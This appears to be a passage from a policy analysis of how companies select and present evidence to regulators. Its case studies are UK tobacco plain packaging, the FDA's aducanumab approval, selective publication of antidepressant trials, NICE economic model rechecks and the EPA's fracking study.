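An agency could adopt one half of Tai's proposal without the other. It could start from a strict position and still record every meeting and invite critics to attend. That would keep most of the incentive to disclose, since companies already have plenty of access.

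### Remedies for overload

Page limits would make commenters choose their best points. Cary Coglianese found that limits on briefs were one reason groups suing the EPA dropped or settled some of their complaints. But twenty-two companies could still each file a comment, and a limit would give them an excuse to leave out their least favourable studies. Limiting only the argument and putting the data in an annex would be safer. Courts would also have to demand less detail in comments, or people who kept to the limit could lose their right to sue.

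Required summaries have a poor record. Environmental impact statements and cost-benefit analyses were meant to make agency decisions easier to follow, but Wagner reports that they often run to hundreds or thousands of pages and that their summary tables are an unreliable guide to the rest. A summary would probably work better if it had consequences, for example if the agency had to answer only the points a commenter included in it.

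Paying for an advocate to oppose industry addresses the imbalance more directly, and Wagner's proposals include appointing advocates where one side is missing. The funding would have to arrive before the comment period, because industry's lead was greatest in the early contacts.

Penalising firms for burying information would be difficult, because a 900-page filing may be an attempt to hide something or an honest attempt to preserve the right to sue. A duty to mention known adverse results in the summary would be easier to enforce. Wagner also suggests heavier sanctions for lawsuits that turn out to have little merit.

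The first reform she proposes would change how courts review rules:

- If a broad range of interests took part, judges would defer to the agency.
- If one side dominated and then sued, judges would defer even more.
- If a group that had lacked the means to take part properly sued, judges would examine the rule closely.

Wagner suggests that an imbalance might begin at four industry comments to every one from a public-interest group, or at ten or even twenty-five to one. The air toxics rules averaged about fifteen to one, so the choice of threshold would matter a great deal. Public-interest groups filed no comments on 52 percent of those rules. A group normally has to comment on a rule to have the right to sue over it, so Wagner would relax that requirement in extreme cases. She would also have agencies log their early contacts, since companies might otherwise shift their efforts to that stage.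 A company could still try to manipulate the ratio by funding a friendly citizens' group.

Language models complicate any remedy that relies on counting comments or pages. A thousand copies of one letter give an agency one point to answer, but a model can quickly draft a hundred different technical objections, and the agency has to work out which are significant. The same tools could help a small group work through a 223-page rule. They could also help the agency sort the comments, but whoever summarises comments partly decides which ones count, a problem the agency already has with contractors.

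## How firms choose and present evidence: tobacco packaging

In 2012 the UK government asked for comments on a proposal to remove branding from cigarette packs, and the four largest tobacco companies replied with 1,521 pages. Researchers later traced many of the sources cited, and a High Court judge examined the evidence of the companies' experts. The researchers' and judge's findings show which evidence the companies chose, how they presented it and what they left out.

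### From proposal to law

Standardised packaging rules allow a company to print a brand's name on the pack, but only in a prescribed style. They ban logos and brand colours, and large health warnings with pictures stand out against a drab background. In December 2012, Australia became the first country to require such packs.

Mr Justice Green recounted the history of plain packaging in Britain in the High Court's *Tobacco Packaging* (2016) judgment. In 2011 the Department of Health commissioned a systematic review, led by researchers at the University of Stirling. They examined 37 studies and concluded that plain packs made cigarettes less appealing, made health warnings more noticeable and believable, and reduced the false impression that some brands were less harmful. They acknowledged that many of the studies had significant flaws and that many asked about hypothetical situations. Nobody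 had run a randomised trial, and no country had yet introduced plain packs, so nobody could observe whether people smoked less as a result.

The consultation opened in April 2012 with 27 questions and a link to the Stirling review. It drew more than 2,400 detailed responses and nearly 666,000 campaign responses. In July 2013 the Health Secretary told Parliament that the government would wait until it could measure the effect in Australia.

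Many members of Parliament didn't want to wait, and some in the House of Lords moved to add the policy to an unrelated bill on children and families. That November the government asked Sir Cyril Chantler, a paediatrician and medical researcher, to review the evidence again. He published his method in advance, met both sides, released transcripts of the main meetings and travelled to Australia. He also had two university groups reappraise the Stirling review, and both thought it was done to a high standard, according to *Just how plain are plain tobacco packs*, a later re-analysis.

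Chantler reported in April 2014 that the packs would very likely contribute, over time, to a "modest but important reduction" in smoking. The government consulted again, this time on draft regulations. Parliament approved them in 2015, and they took effect on 20 May 2016.

### What the companies cited

The companies' submissions to the 2012 consultation cited 143 pieces of research. In *A critical evaluation of the volume, relevance and quality of evidence* (BMJ Open, 2014), Hatchard and colleagues analysed the 77 that the companies used to argue that standardised packs wouldn't work. Only 17 of these were about standardised packs. None of the 17 had been peer-reviewed, and the industry had commissioned or had links to 14 of them.

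Much of the other evidence the companies cited was peer-reviewed research on why young people start smoking. The researchers had no apparent link to the industry, but their studies didn't explicitly address packaging.

Hatchard and colleagues compared this record with the Stirling review. All 37 of its studies were about standardised packs, none had industry links, and 21 were in peer-reviewed journals. The comparison is unfair on relevance, because a systematic review of packaging studies will naturally consist of studies about packaging. A better test is to compare companies with other participants in the same consultation. *Use of supporting evidence by health and industry organisations in the consultation* (Hardie, McCool and Freeman, 2022) does this for New Zealand's 2020 proposals on e-cigarettes. It assesses the sources cited by the industry and by the health sector on the same two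 measures, publication type and links to the tobacco industry.

An official reading a citation also needs to know who paid for the work. *'It will harm business and increase illicit trade'* (Evans-Reeves, Hatchard and Gilmore, 2014) examined another 74 pieces of evidence that the companies had used to predict economic damage and more smuggling. The researchers judged the quality poor and had to investigate to find out which pieces had industry connections. Cancer Research UK, in *Tobacco industry evidence on standardised packaging exposed as weak or off topic* (2014), called for more transparency about the sources of evidence.

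A funding statement beside each cited study would be more useful than a general declaration of interests, which would add little because everyone knows that British American Tobacco (BAT) sells cigarettes. A company could easily provide one for the studies it had paid for itself. In one case officials supplied the missing context. The industry relied on a report by the accountants KPMG that showed a rise in illicit tobacco in Australia. Officials told ministers that tobacco companies had funded the report, and that KPMG itself had called it a misrepresentation to use the report as evidence that plain packs could by themselves increase smuggling.

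Green pointed out that even when an author declares an interest, readers may be unable to tell whether it distorted a complicated analysis.

### How two companies used their sources

For *Representation and Misrepresentation of Scientific Evidence in Contemporary Tobacco Regulation* (2014), Ulucanlar, Fooks and colleagues selected 105 pages from the submissions of BAT and Japan Tobacco International (JTI). The pages dealt with whether the packs would work and included parts of three expert reports. The researchers compared each use of a published study with the original and sorted the companies' arguments by theme. They also checked one expert's criticisms of two studies in detail. The 105 pages took an experienced researcher 26 working days, more time than most civil servants could spare.

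The simplest technique was misleading quotation. Ulucanlar and colleagues counted 28 instances in 15 pages of BAT's main submission and 13 in 26 pages of JTI's. JTI, for instance, accurately quoted the Stirling researchers as finding that the "overall pattern of findings is mixed", but omitted the rest of the sentence, which said that the findings tended to support the view that plain packs would deter smoking. BAT went further when it cited a survey of people's reasons for quitting and remarked that none of the main reasons involved packaging, even though the survey hadn't offered packaging as an answer.

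Ulucanlar and colleagues called the second technique "mimicked scientific critique", meaning criticism that looks like peer review but applies standards no study could meet. The companies' experts examined 23 of the 37 studies in the Stirling review and judged all of them flawed and unreliable. The Stirling team had rated 21 of them as medium quality and two as high. One study asked young women to rate different cigarette packs. JTI's expert Devinney, a business professor, objected that each score depended on the pack it was compared with, but the women had rated the packs one at a time.

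The experts also wanted evidence of what smokers actually did, ideally from a long trial that introduced plain packs in some cities, chosen at random, and not in others. Smokers would have carried packs between cities and spoiled the comparison. The demand was also circular, because the government couldn't introduce the packs without proof that they changed behaviour, and nobody could get that proof until a government introduced them. BAT and JTI were also prepared to discount Australian results, on the grounds that differences between the two markets might make any comparison unreliable.

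One expert objected, correctly in principle, that consistent results from studies with the same weakness should give no extra confidence. If every study asks people how they feel about a pack, even a hundred studies won't show how much those people smoke. Chantler replied that the results were consistent across several study designs and countries, and that he knew of no convincing evidence to the contrary. Such consistency makes a shared weakness less likely but doesn't rule it out.

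The third technique, "evidential landscaping", means promoting a parallel body of evidence while leaving out relevant research that the company holds. JTI submitted a report by two marketing professors who explained smoking by habit, goals, peer influence and self-control. All of these may matter, but that doesn't show that packaging has no effect. None of the four companies cited its own research on packaging, although the consultation had asked for any further evidence on the subject. Documents released through American lawsuits show that several tobacco companies had studied how pack design affects smokers' perceptions of taste and risk, and the product's appeal to young people.

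Because those documents had shown that tobacco companies did such research, officials could interpret its omission much as Grossman's apple buyers interpret a blank label. Chantler came close to doing this when he remarked that the industry had had ample opportunity to present its "undoubtedly extensive" market research but had produced it only when American courts were involved.

The study by Ulucanlar and colleagues has weaknesses. They examined two of the four submissions, and only the parts about whether the packs would work. One researcher did most of the coding, and two others checked 13 percent of it. When they assessed Devinney's criticisms, they took comments from the researchers he had criticised. They didn't check health charities' submissions in the same way, so the study can't show how much more often the companies misquoted evidence than other campaigners did. The evidence of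 misquotation is the firmest part of the study because anyone can compare the quotations with the originals, whereas deciding whether a critique is genuine or "mimicked" takes more judgement.

### The companies' case

The companies argued that packaging doesn't influence whether people start or stop smoking. On their account, branding helps existing smokers tell products apart and helps manufacturers compete for them. They also predicted that standardised packs would increase smoking:

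1. With every pack equally drab, smokers would lose their loyalty to particular brands.
2. They would switch to cheaper ones, which the companies called "downtrading".
3. They would then pay less for each cigarette, and people generally buy more of a product when it costs less.

The companies also expected more smuggling, job losses and the destruction of valuable trade marks. An expert for Philip Morris estimated the company's loss of brand value at between £340 million and £515 million. The companies said the government could raise the tax if it wanted less smoking.

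The tobacco companies vigorously defended their experts as eminent professors who weren't wrong just because they were paid for their time. They argued that tobacco research was so polarised that any peer reviewer would belong to one camp or the other, whereas a court could examine the reports in public. They also said their experts had given the government's experts all their data and calculations. In their view, the criteria used by Hatchard and colleagues didn't measure quality, because a study's funding and place of publication don't determine whether it is correct.

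That last objection is sound, and it would be decisive if officials could check every study themselves. They can't, so they have to use a rougher guide to which evidence to trust.

### The experts in court

BAT, Philip Morris, JTI and Imperial Tobacco all challenged the regulations, and the High Court heard the case in December 2015. The companies relied on 25 expert reports and the government on five. The Department of Health's chief economist testified that the department had given "limited weight" to the companies' expert evidence in the consultation. BAT argued that this was unlawful.

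To judge whether expert evidence was trustworthy, Green asked whether other researchers had reviewed it, whether its author had dealt with contrary findings and the client's internal documents, and whether anyone else could reproduce the result. He drew partly on the practice of competition regulators, who often receive elaborate economic models from companies with a stake in the outcome. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority expects such companies to hand over their data and code on request so that its economists can rerun the analysis. Green said he used the same standards for both sides and applied no special rule to tobacco companies, although the World Health Organization's tobacco treaty urges governments to be wary of the industry.

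The government's expert, Professor Hammond, had already reviewed the companies' reports. Seven of nine mentioned neither "addiction" nor "nicotine". Six of the companies' experts had considered the published research, more than 90 studies and reports, and accepted none of it as relevant and reliable. The companies called Hammond a "tobacco control man", and Green saw some merit in the description. He checked Hammond's criticisms one by one against the documents in the court file and found that every criticism he could properly check was valid. The companies mostly disputed the standards rather than Hammond's facts.

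Green repeatedly asked the companies what internal research they had. JTI answered that it had "no interest in information about minor's consumption of tobacco products", which Green found remarkable because most smokers start before they are 18. Philip Morris said that, as far as its lawyers knew, it had made no detailed assessment of how the packs had affected smoking in Australia. Green found this perplexing. The only compelling reason he could think of for avoiding such research was fear that a court or regulator might one day read it.

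He couldn't prove that suspicion, and an official running a consultation would be even less able to. But he offered a rule that works whether or not a company is hiding something. If a company doesn't supply what others need to verify its research, including internal documents where necessary, a decision-maker may give the research less weight, and the company can't fairly complain.

The court could not settle one dispute by itself. The researchers Kaul and Wolf had looked for an effect of the packs on Australian smoking rates and found none. Several of the companies' experts relied on this work, and there was evidence that the industry had funded it. Diethelm and Farley then reworked the data and reached the opposite conclusion. Green wrote that he was "not (remotely) in a position to decide who is right", and treated the exchange as an argument for peer review.

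Green rejected all the challenges. He held that the government was entitled to find that the companies' evidence fell below acceptable standards, although he thought some of it was of high quality. Officials had summarised the companies' arguments fairly for ministers and had not advised them in the briefing to give the evidence less weight because of its methods. Green also held that the government had proved its case on the packs whatever the faults in the companies' methods, so his decision to uphold the regulations didn't depend on his view of the companies' experts.

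Green worried that a court faced with this much technical material might reject a sound challenge simply because it couldn't untangle the evidence. BAT, JTI and Imperial were among those who took the case to the Court of Appeal, which upheld the regulations in November 2016, as Litigation Letter reported in *Court of Appeal upholds tobacco packaging regulations*.

### What the evidence changed

The companies' evidence appears to have delayed the policy. Ulucanlar and colleagues cite parliamentary debates and media statements suggesting that the government hesitated in 2013 mainly because it doubted the evidence and expected to be sued. Leaked documents show that Philip Morris planned to urge the government to "wait and see what happens in Australia", and the government decided to do that. But waiting was also an obvious option because Australia had only just introduced the policy, and officials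 had presented it to ministers as one of four options. Ulucanlar and colleagues accept that they can't establish how much the companies influenced the decision.

The government changed course in April 2014, about nine months after deciding to wait. Drafting and consultation would have taken some of the time until 2016 anyway. Even a short delay may have mattered, since 600 children aged 11 to 15 took up smoking each day, according to the judgment. The policy survived largely because members of Parliament forced the government to reconsider and Chantler could test the companies' criticisms with help from people the companies hadn't chosen.

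The companies' submissions also raised points that deserved an answer. Chantler asked an independent economist about one of them, downtrading. The economist agreed that smokers would probably move to cheaper brands, but said they would do so because cigarettes had become less desirable, which should lower consumption. That reasoning undercut the companies' conclusion. The Department of Health accepted that some downtrading might occur and noted that the Treasury could raise taxes to offset any fall in prices.

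On smuggling, the tax authority advised ministers that it had found no evidence that the packs would have a significant effect on the size of the illicit market. Officials also calculated that the policy would do more harm than good only if about 21 percent of the legal market, and the same share of the people who would otherwise have quit, switched to untaxed tobacco. Such a calculation is useful when the evidence comes from interested parties, because officials can reach a decision without knowing exactly how many people would switch.

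The first results from Australia favoured the policy but didn't show how large its effect was. In a 2016 review that combined surveys with statistical analysis, the Australian government concluded that the packs were beginning to achieve their aims. The companies' experts analysed Australian data and argued that the packs had increased smoking. Green preferred the government's evidence. Chantler had expected the effect of the packs to be hard to isolate, because Australia had raised tobacco taxes and manufacturers had changed their pack sizes over the same period.

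The effect of plain packaging is similarly hard to isolate in Britain. Evans-Reeves, Hiscock and colleagues (2019), in *Prospective longitudinal study of tobacco company adaptation to standardised packaging*, note that the new packs arrived together with European restrictions on pack sizes and product descriptions. A fall in British smoking after 2016 could therefore reflect the plain packs, the European rules or both. Any effect of the packs also depends on how the companies responded, which the researchers tracked through sales data, monthly purchases and trade advertising.

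## Drug companies' evidence, and the agencies that recheck it

A drug company can't pick its evidence as freely as the tobacco companies did in the packaging consultation. Before it can sell a new drug in the United States, it has to give the FDA the results of every mid-stage and late-stage trial it has run. The agency already has the plan for each trial, so the company can't hide one that went badly or switch to a more favorable outcome measure afterwards, as Turner, Cipriani and colleagues explain in *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (2022).

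FDA staff then review the data and may call an advisory committee, which normally gets separate briefing documents from the company and the agency. Michael Carome of the consumer group Public Citizen said in Drug Discovery Trends' *Why FDA's approval of aducanumab was unprecedented* that the FDA's document tends to be more balanced than the company's and often contradicts it. The FDA generally follows the committee's advice but doesn't have to.

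### Two trials of aducanumab

Biogen's Alzheimer's drug aducanumab, sold as Aduhelm, is an antibody that clears plaques of a protein called amyloid beta from the brain. In 2015 Biogen began two large, identically designed trials, 301 and 302, which compared a low dose and a high dose with a placebo. It stopped both in March 2019, after an analysis of data from about half the patients found that neither was likely to succeed.

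Doctors had continued assessing patients during that analysis, and the fuller data looked different. In trial 302, patients on the high dose declined 0.39 points less on an 18-point scale than those on placebo. In trial 301, the high-dose group did slightly worse than the placebo group.

That May, at a conference in Philadelphia, Biogen's head of research described the findings to Billy Dunn, who led the FDA's neurology work. In June the company and the agency agreed to analyse the data together. The House Committees on Oversight and Reform and Energy and Commerce counted at least 115 meetings, calls and substantive email exchanges between Biogen and the FDA over the next year (the categories in the committees' report add up to 118). Nobody knows the true total, because the FDA didn't keep a full record. Biogen took the notes at the working sessions and emailed them to the agency.

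Minutes of the working group's first session appear in the House Committees' *Aduhelm Investigation* (2022), a collection of FDA documents. The group's first job was to "virtually complete" the two trials, which meant using statistical models to fill in data that the patients would have provided if Biogen hadn't stopped early. It then looked for reasons why trial 301 might have failed even if the drug worked, and found two candidates:

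- Patients with a gene variant that made the drug's main side effect more likely had at first received a lower dose. Trial 301 had enrolled more of its patients before Biogen changed this rule, so fewer of them got the full high dose for long.
- A few patients who declined unusually fast had ended up in trial 301's high-dose group.

Patients in trial 301 who received the highest dose for a long time without interruption seemed to do about as well as similar patients in trial 302.

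The FDA's own statisticians weren't persuaded. A trial assigns patients to groups at random so that the groups differ only in treatment, and an analysis that picks out the patients who received the most doses loses that protection. The statisticians also found that after the change of rule, the low dose in trial 302 appeared to help more than the high dose, the opposite of what the dosing explanation predicts. Patients in that trial who lost more plaque also didn't reliably do better. The agency's pharmacologists replied that comparing individuals can miss a strong relationship that shows up across groups.

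The lead statistical reviewer told colleagues in September 2019 that the evidence fell short of the legal standard. The working group stopped inviting the statisticians to its sessions around October, though they still attended the formal meetings. In October, the neurology team told Biogen that the evidence pointed towards full approval. Biogen hadn't yet applied for it, and the advisory committee wouldn't meet for another year.

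### The joint briefing document

The FDA had used joint briefing documents nine times before, always for cancer drugs. Its cancer office had introduced them to reduce repetition. Staff there later said they would hesitate to use one when FDA reviewers disagreed with each other.

The FDA's neurology office drafted the aducanumab document with Biogen over several months. Biogen saw the FDA's responses to its arguments in advance and could write its own sections with them in mind. In October 2020, FDA staff asked Biogen to move an agency-written paragraph into the company's section. The statisticians first heard of the joint document when they received a draft, two or three days before their comments were due.

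Their dissent did go to the committee, as the last appendix. It started on page 246 of a document of more than 300 pages, and the table of contents listed it only as "Appendix 2". The main text leaned towards approval. Biogen's shares rose 44 percent when the FDA released the briefing documents, according to Citeline's *Outlook For Biogen's Aducanumab Brightens Based On FDA Clues*.

The committee's eleven members were harder to convince than the investors. None voted to recommend approval, and several complained that the briefing materials dwelt on arguments in the drug's favour. So the document probably did little harm to the committee's deliberations. The members were specialists, had access to the appendix, and heard a statistician present the case against the drug at the meeting.

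### Approval by another route

In the spring of 2021 the FDA presented the evidence to a council of its own senior experts. Most of them thought it too weak for ordinary approval and wanted another trial. One suggested considering *accelerated approval*, which lets the FDA approve a drug for a serious disease based on its effect on something, such as the amount of plaque, that is reasonably likely to predict a benefit to patients. The company must then run another trial to confirm the benefit. Three weeks after the council's last meeting, the FDA told Biogen that it was considering this route, and it approved the drug on 7 June.

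Neither the council nor the advisory committee had a proper chance to discuss using amyloid as a stand-in for evidence that patients benefited. Dunn had told the committee that the FDA was not doing this, and in its 2018 guidance the agency had said there was no sufficiently reliable evidence for doing so. Three committee members resigned after the approval.

The FDA answered that it had learned more since the committee met. Data from two similar drugs, lecanemab and donanemab, had linked plaque removal to slower decline, and the FDA concluded that aducanumab met the requirements for accelerated approval. The officials in charge of drugs, biological products and cancer treatments all supported the decision, but the head of the statistics office opposed it. Later, in the autumn of 2022, lecanemab slowed decline in a large trial, while Roche's gantenerumab, which also targets amyloid, failed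 in two. The lecanemab result is only indirect evidence about aducanumab.

An internal FDA review, completed eight days before the approval, found the amount of contact with Biogen unusual but appropriate, given how badly patients needed a treatment. It found the joint document inappropriate in this case because the agency's own reviewers disagreed. After the congressional report came out, the FDA said frequent contact with companies was part of its job and that it had started making changes (Axios, *Congressional probe faults FDA on Biogen Alzheimer's drug approval*). Biogen said it stood by the integrity of its actions.

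It is hard to tell how much Biogen's closeness to the agency mattered. Dunn already thought in June 2019 that trial 302 might be "a home run", so the working group may have reflected his enthusiasm more than created it. Senior officials outside the group also backed the approval, and a wish to offer something to patients with few options could explain their decision without any influence from Biogen. The records show more clearly that, for much of the year in which the FDA's neurologists made up their minds, Biogen took part in discussions that didn't include the agency's most sceptical reviewers.

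### What became of the drug, and of joint documents

Aducanumab failed commercially. Those who would have had to pay for it asked for the evidence of benefit that the FDA had agreed to wait for. Biogen set the price at $56,000 a year and soon halved it. Several large hospitals and insurers declined to use or cover the drug. It earned $3 million in 2021, although Biogen had once estimated peak sales of $18 billion a year. In April 2022 Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, limited coverage to patients in approved studies. Biogen dismantled most of its sales operation the following month, and announced in January 2024 that it would stop selling the drug and end the trial meant to confirm its benefit.

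The internal review recommended using joint briefing documents only when FDA staff agree about the data. In December 2024 the FDA (2024) issued draft guidance on joint documents for cancer drugs. The company fills in its sections, using no more than 35 pages plus 20 pages of appendices, and submits them at least eight weeks before the meeting. The FDA then adds its assessment in separate sections. It doesn't edit the company's text, and the company can't see the FDA's text until the document is final.

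Under these rules FDA staff could not have traded drafts with Biogen. But the guidance doesn't address disagreement among FDA reviewers, the subject of the internal review's main objection to the aducanumab document. It also covers only cancer drugs, isn't binding, and was still a draft in July 2026, according to the FDA. Citeline's *Point-Counterpoint* reported that most of the agency's other drug offices seemed likely to keep separate documents. Richard Pazdur, the head of the agency's cancer centre, wanted to make joint documents standard for cancer drugs, but Caleb Alexander, a former member of the committee that considered aducanumab, called them risky.

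### Trials that the journals left out

Biogen's critics could argue about trial 301 because they knew it existed. Doctors who look up a drug in the medical journals can't treat a missing trial as bad news if they don't know it exists, and no regulator makes companies publish every result there. Researchers can use the FDA's files to measure how much is missing from the journals.

Turner's group first made the comparison in *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (2008). The group took 74 trials of 12 antidepressants, with 12,564 patients, from the FDA's files and searched for the matching articles. The 2022 study did the same for 30 trials of four newer drugs, with 13,747 patients.

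| | 12 older drugs | 4 newer drugs |
|---|---|---|
| Trials that the FDA judged positive | 38 of 74 (51%) | 15 of 30 (50%) |
| Positive trials published | 37 | 15 |
| Other trials published openly as such | 3 | 7 |
| Other trials published as if positive | 11 | 2 |
| Other trials not published | 22 | 6 |
| Published trials that looked positive | 48 of 51 (94%) | 17 of 24 (71%) |
| Average effect in the FDA's files | 0.31 | 0.24 |
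| Average effect in the journals | 0.41 | 0.29 |

A doctor who had read every article about the older drugs would have overestimated their effect (the difference between drug and placebo, in standard deviations) by about a third. The drugs still beat placebo in the complete data, so selective publication exaggerated a real benefit. The 2008 study couldn't establish whether the companies had withheld the missing trials or the journals had rejected them.

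The two newer trials that looked positive in print show how this can happen without a false number. Both tested desvenlafaxine, and neither found a significant benefit. A single article combined their results, using a different method than planned to account for patients who dropped out. The combined result was significant and appeared in the abstract, but the article didn't report the two separate failures until the fifth page of the results. When Turner and colleagues combined the trials using the planned method, the effect was 0.10, too small to distinguish from chance.

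Reporting has clearly improved. In the 2022 study, the share of negative trials that companies reported openly rose from 11 percent for the older drugs to 47 percent for the newer ones. (The 11 percent is 4 of 37 trials; the 2008 study's figure was 3 of 36.) For the two newest drugs, the articles matched the FDA's files in every trial. In the years between the two sets of drugs, leading journals began to refuse trials not registered in advance, and a 2007 law required companies to register trials and report results publicly. These rules probably helped, though lawsuits and bad publicity may also have contributed, and the government did little to enforce the law, leaving more than $5 billion in fines uncollected by 2022.

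The newer sample covers only four drugs, and five of its six unpublished trials tested one of them, vilazodone. The gap between journals and files also disappeared when Turner and colleagues counted only doses that the FDA had clearly approved. Both studies measured whether the drugs work, not whether they are safe, and companies may report side effects less fully.

### Rerunning the company's model in England

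A company that wants the National Health Service to buy its drug has to persuade another body, the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), that the drug is worth its price. Here an outside group takes the company's calculation apart before the committee decides. *Cladribine Tablets for the First-Line Treatment of Relapsing-Remitting Multiple Sclerosis*, a paper about one of these appraisals, describes the procedure, which runs roughly like this:

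1. NICE sets the question: which patients the drug is for, which treatments to compare it with, and which outcomes count.
2. The company submits its clinical evidence and builds an economic model.
3. A publicly funded academic group, called an evidence review group, criticises the submission. It usually also changes the model and runs it again.
4. A committee considers the submission and the group's report, and hears from doctors and others with an interest. It usually issues a draft recommendation for comment before the final one.

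The model estimates what the NHS would pay for each extra year of good health. Economists count health in quality-adjusted life years, or QALYs, where one QALY is a year in full health and a year in poor health counts for less. The figure that matters most is

cost per QALY = (cost of the new drug − cost of current treatment) / (QALYs with the new drug − QALYs with current treatment)

NICE's committees treat £20,000 to £30,000 per QALY as a rough limit, though they accept some drugs above it. A drug that costs £10,000 more than current treatment and adds half a QALY comes out at £20,000 per QALY, which looks like good value. If it adds only a quarter of a QALY, the figure is £40,000. The company has to estimate that gain over years that its trial may not have covered, so the result depends a good deal on assumptions that are not obviously right or wrong.

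The appraisal of the cancer drug pemetrexed shows that assumptions can matter much more than arithmetic. The company put the cost at £33,732 per QALY. The academic group found an arithmetic error, and correcting it raised the figure by £85. Addressing all the problems the group identified raised it to £47,239.

In another case, the maker of rivaroxaban, a drug that prevents strokes, claimed a cost of £18,883 per QALY compared with warfarin, the older treatment. The group ran 21 new analyses, with results as high as £62,568, and the committee at first accepted that the true figure might be that high. After the company did more work, the committee settled on a range from £2,870, the company's new estimate, to £29,500, and accepted the drug as good value.

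### How often the rechecks mattered

*The type and impact of Evidence Review Group (ERG) exploratory analyses* (Carroll, Kaltenthaler and Hill-McManus, 2017) reviewed 100 appraisals that NICE carried out between 2009 and 2014. The academic Evidence Review Groups ran new analyses in 93 of them, an average of eight or nine per appraisal. Of these reports, 89 percent tested matters of judgement, such as how often patients would need a heart scan. About 35 percent corrected a plain error, and 18 percent addressed a breach of NICE's rules or of good practice, such as leaving out a relevant competing treatment. In 48 percent, the group also calculated its own preferred figure.

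The committees cited at least one of the new analyses as grounds for 72 percent of their draft recommendations and 47 percent of their final ones. The share fell because companies usually responded to an unfavourable draft with a new model, which the group then checked. Only 14 of the 81 draft recommendations were favourable, compared with 72 of the 100 final ones.

Some of that swing came from price cuts, so it doesn't necessarily mean that the companies wore NICE down. Companies offered a discount after the draft in 23 appraisals, and the recommendation improved in 15 of them. In those cases, the recheck probably helped the NHS get a better price even though it didn't keep the drug out.

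A committee may cite an analysis that didn't change its decision, so these percentages don't show how many decisions would have gone the other way without one. The researchers also came from institutions that did such reviews. Two of the teams had carried out nearly a third of the appraisals in the study, though neither coded its own reports.

A later study, *Assessment of technical errors and validation processes in economic models* (Radeva, Hopkin and colleagues, 2020), found errors far more often. It examined all 41 appraisals that NICE completed in 2017, and 39 had reported errors. Nineteen models had one to four errors, sixteen had five to nine, and four had more than ten. Most were mistakes in copying figures, in logic or in calculation. Every model had gone through at least one kind of validation before the company submitted it.

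The models didn't necessarily get worse between the two studies. Carroll and colleagues counted an error only if the group reran the model to fix it and got a new cost per QALY, whereas Radeva and colleagues counted any technical error that NICE's documents mentioned. Many of the errors were probably harmless. Eight of the 2017 appraisals had errors serious enough to appear in NICE's final document, and all eight drugs still got a positive recommendation. The companies may not have gained from their mistakes either. Although the three corrections that Carroll and colleagues quote all made the drug look worse, by £19, £85 and £370 per QALY, these were chosen as illustrations and are too few to establish a pattern.

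### What rechecking can and can't find

NICE's academic groups and the FDA's statisticians both practise *independent re-analysis*, a fresh calculation from a company's raw data or model by people whom the company neither chose nor controls. The analysts need the working model or the data on individual patients, not just the company's results. They also need enough time, funding from someone other than the company, and a way to get their findings to the people who decide. NICE's committees receive the academic group's report as one of their main documents. When the FDA's statisticians rechecked aducanumab, however, their review reached the advisory committee at the back of a document that their opponents had written with the company.

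Outsiders usually can't repeat the work. *Trastuzumab Deruxtecan for Treating HER2-Positive Unresectable or Metastatic Breast Cancer* describes an appraisal in which the economic model was commercially confidential. In such cases, the public has to trust the academic group, which is still much better than trusting the company.

The checks have different blind spots:

| Check | What it can catch | What it can miss |
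|---|---|---|
| FDA's advance copies of trial plans | A hidden trial, or an outcome switched after the results | A trial designed to avoid bad news |
| Re-analysis by FDA statisticians | An explanation that depends on hand-picked patients | Anything the trial didn't measure |
| Advisory committee | Weak reasoning in the briefing documents | A question that the agency never puts to it |
| NICE's academic groups | Wrong sums, doubtful assumptions, missing comparisons | A trial that the company neither published nor submitted |

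Combining checks can close some of these gaps. An academic group that relied on the journals could have rerun a model of one of the older antidepressants perfectly and still got the wrong answer, because the failed trials weren't in the journals. With the FDA's files, it could have included those trials.

No combination of checks can make up for a missing trial. The FDA first approved aducanumab for everyone with Alzheimer's, although Biogen had tested it only in people with mild symptoms. The agency itself had suggested the broad wording. The House Committees found that some of Biogen's staff worried about the lack of evidence for patients at later stages, but that the company apparently didn't pass those worries on. The FDA narrowed the wording a month later.

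The trials also included too few Black participants. Older Black Americans may develop Alzheimer's at up to twice the rate of white Americans, yet only 0.6 percent of the participants were Black, and six Black people were assigned to the dose that the FDA approved. With so few, even a statistician who carefully reanalyzed Biogen's data could learn almost nothing about how well the drug worked for Black patients or how safe it was for them. Biogen promised to include many more Black and Latino patients in the confirmatory trial, but ended that trial when it gave up the drug.

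## How control of access limits what can be known: fracking

When the EPA studied fracking, it faced a gap like the one in Biogen's trials, because hardly anyone had measured the water before drilling began. To frack a well, a company pumps water, sand and chemicals into underground rock at high enough pressure to crack it. The sand props the cracks open so that oil or gas can flow through them and up the well.

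By 2015 fracked wells produced about half of America's oil and nearly 70 percent of its gas, according to EPA's *Hydraulic Fracturing for Oil and Gas* (2016), the final report of a national study of fracking and drinking water. The study took six years and cost $29 million, but the agency couldn't estimate how often fracking contaminates water. The best way to find out required access to land that the companies controlled.

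### Why the first measurement matters

Suppose a family living near a gas well finds methane in its tap water. The methane may have escaped from the well, but it also occurs naturally in groundwater, and an abandoned well nearby could have let it in. If somebody sampled the water before the drilling, a second sample will show whether anything changed. Otherwise the company can answer that the methane was always there. The industry gave that kind of answer when other studies found chemicals in water wells, according to InsideClimate News' *Can Fracking Pollute Drinking Water?*

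Researchers who have no water samples from before drilling can compare homes near gas wells with homes farther away. A Duke University team did this in northeastern Pennsylvania and found six times as much methane, on average, in water wells within a kilometre of fracking. But companies drill where there is gas, so the water nearby may have held more methane before drilling began. A before-and-after study avoids this problem by comparing each place with itself. It has to run long enough to account for seasonal changes, and there should be no other fracking nearby.

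### Two studies that never began

In March 2010, a committee of the House of Representatives urged the EPA to study the question. The Driller reported that the agency planned before-and-after studies at two of its seven case study sites. Its scientists wanted to sample the water before a company developed the site, after it built the well, before and after the fracking, and during gas production. Geoffrey Thyne, a geochemist on the panel that reviewed the plan, thought such studies were the most important thing the agency could do.

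The EPA had no *information-gathering power* that covered this work, meaning a legal right to demand documents, data, tests or entry, with penalties for refusal. University researchers had asked homeowners for access, but the EPA ruled that out. Groundwater moves slowly, so the agency wanted its monitoring wells as close as possible to the gas wells, on company land. Almost every company refused, which gave more leverage to the two willing to talk, Chesapeake Energy and Range Resources.

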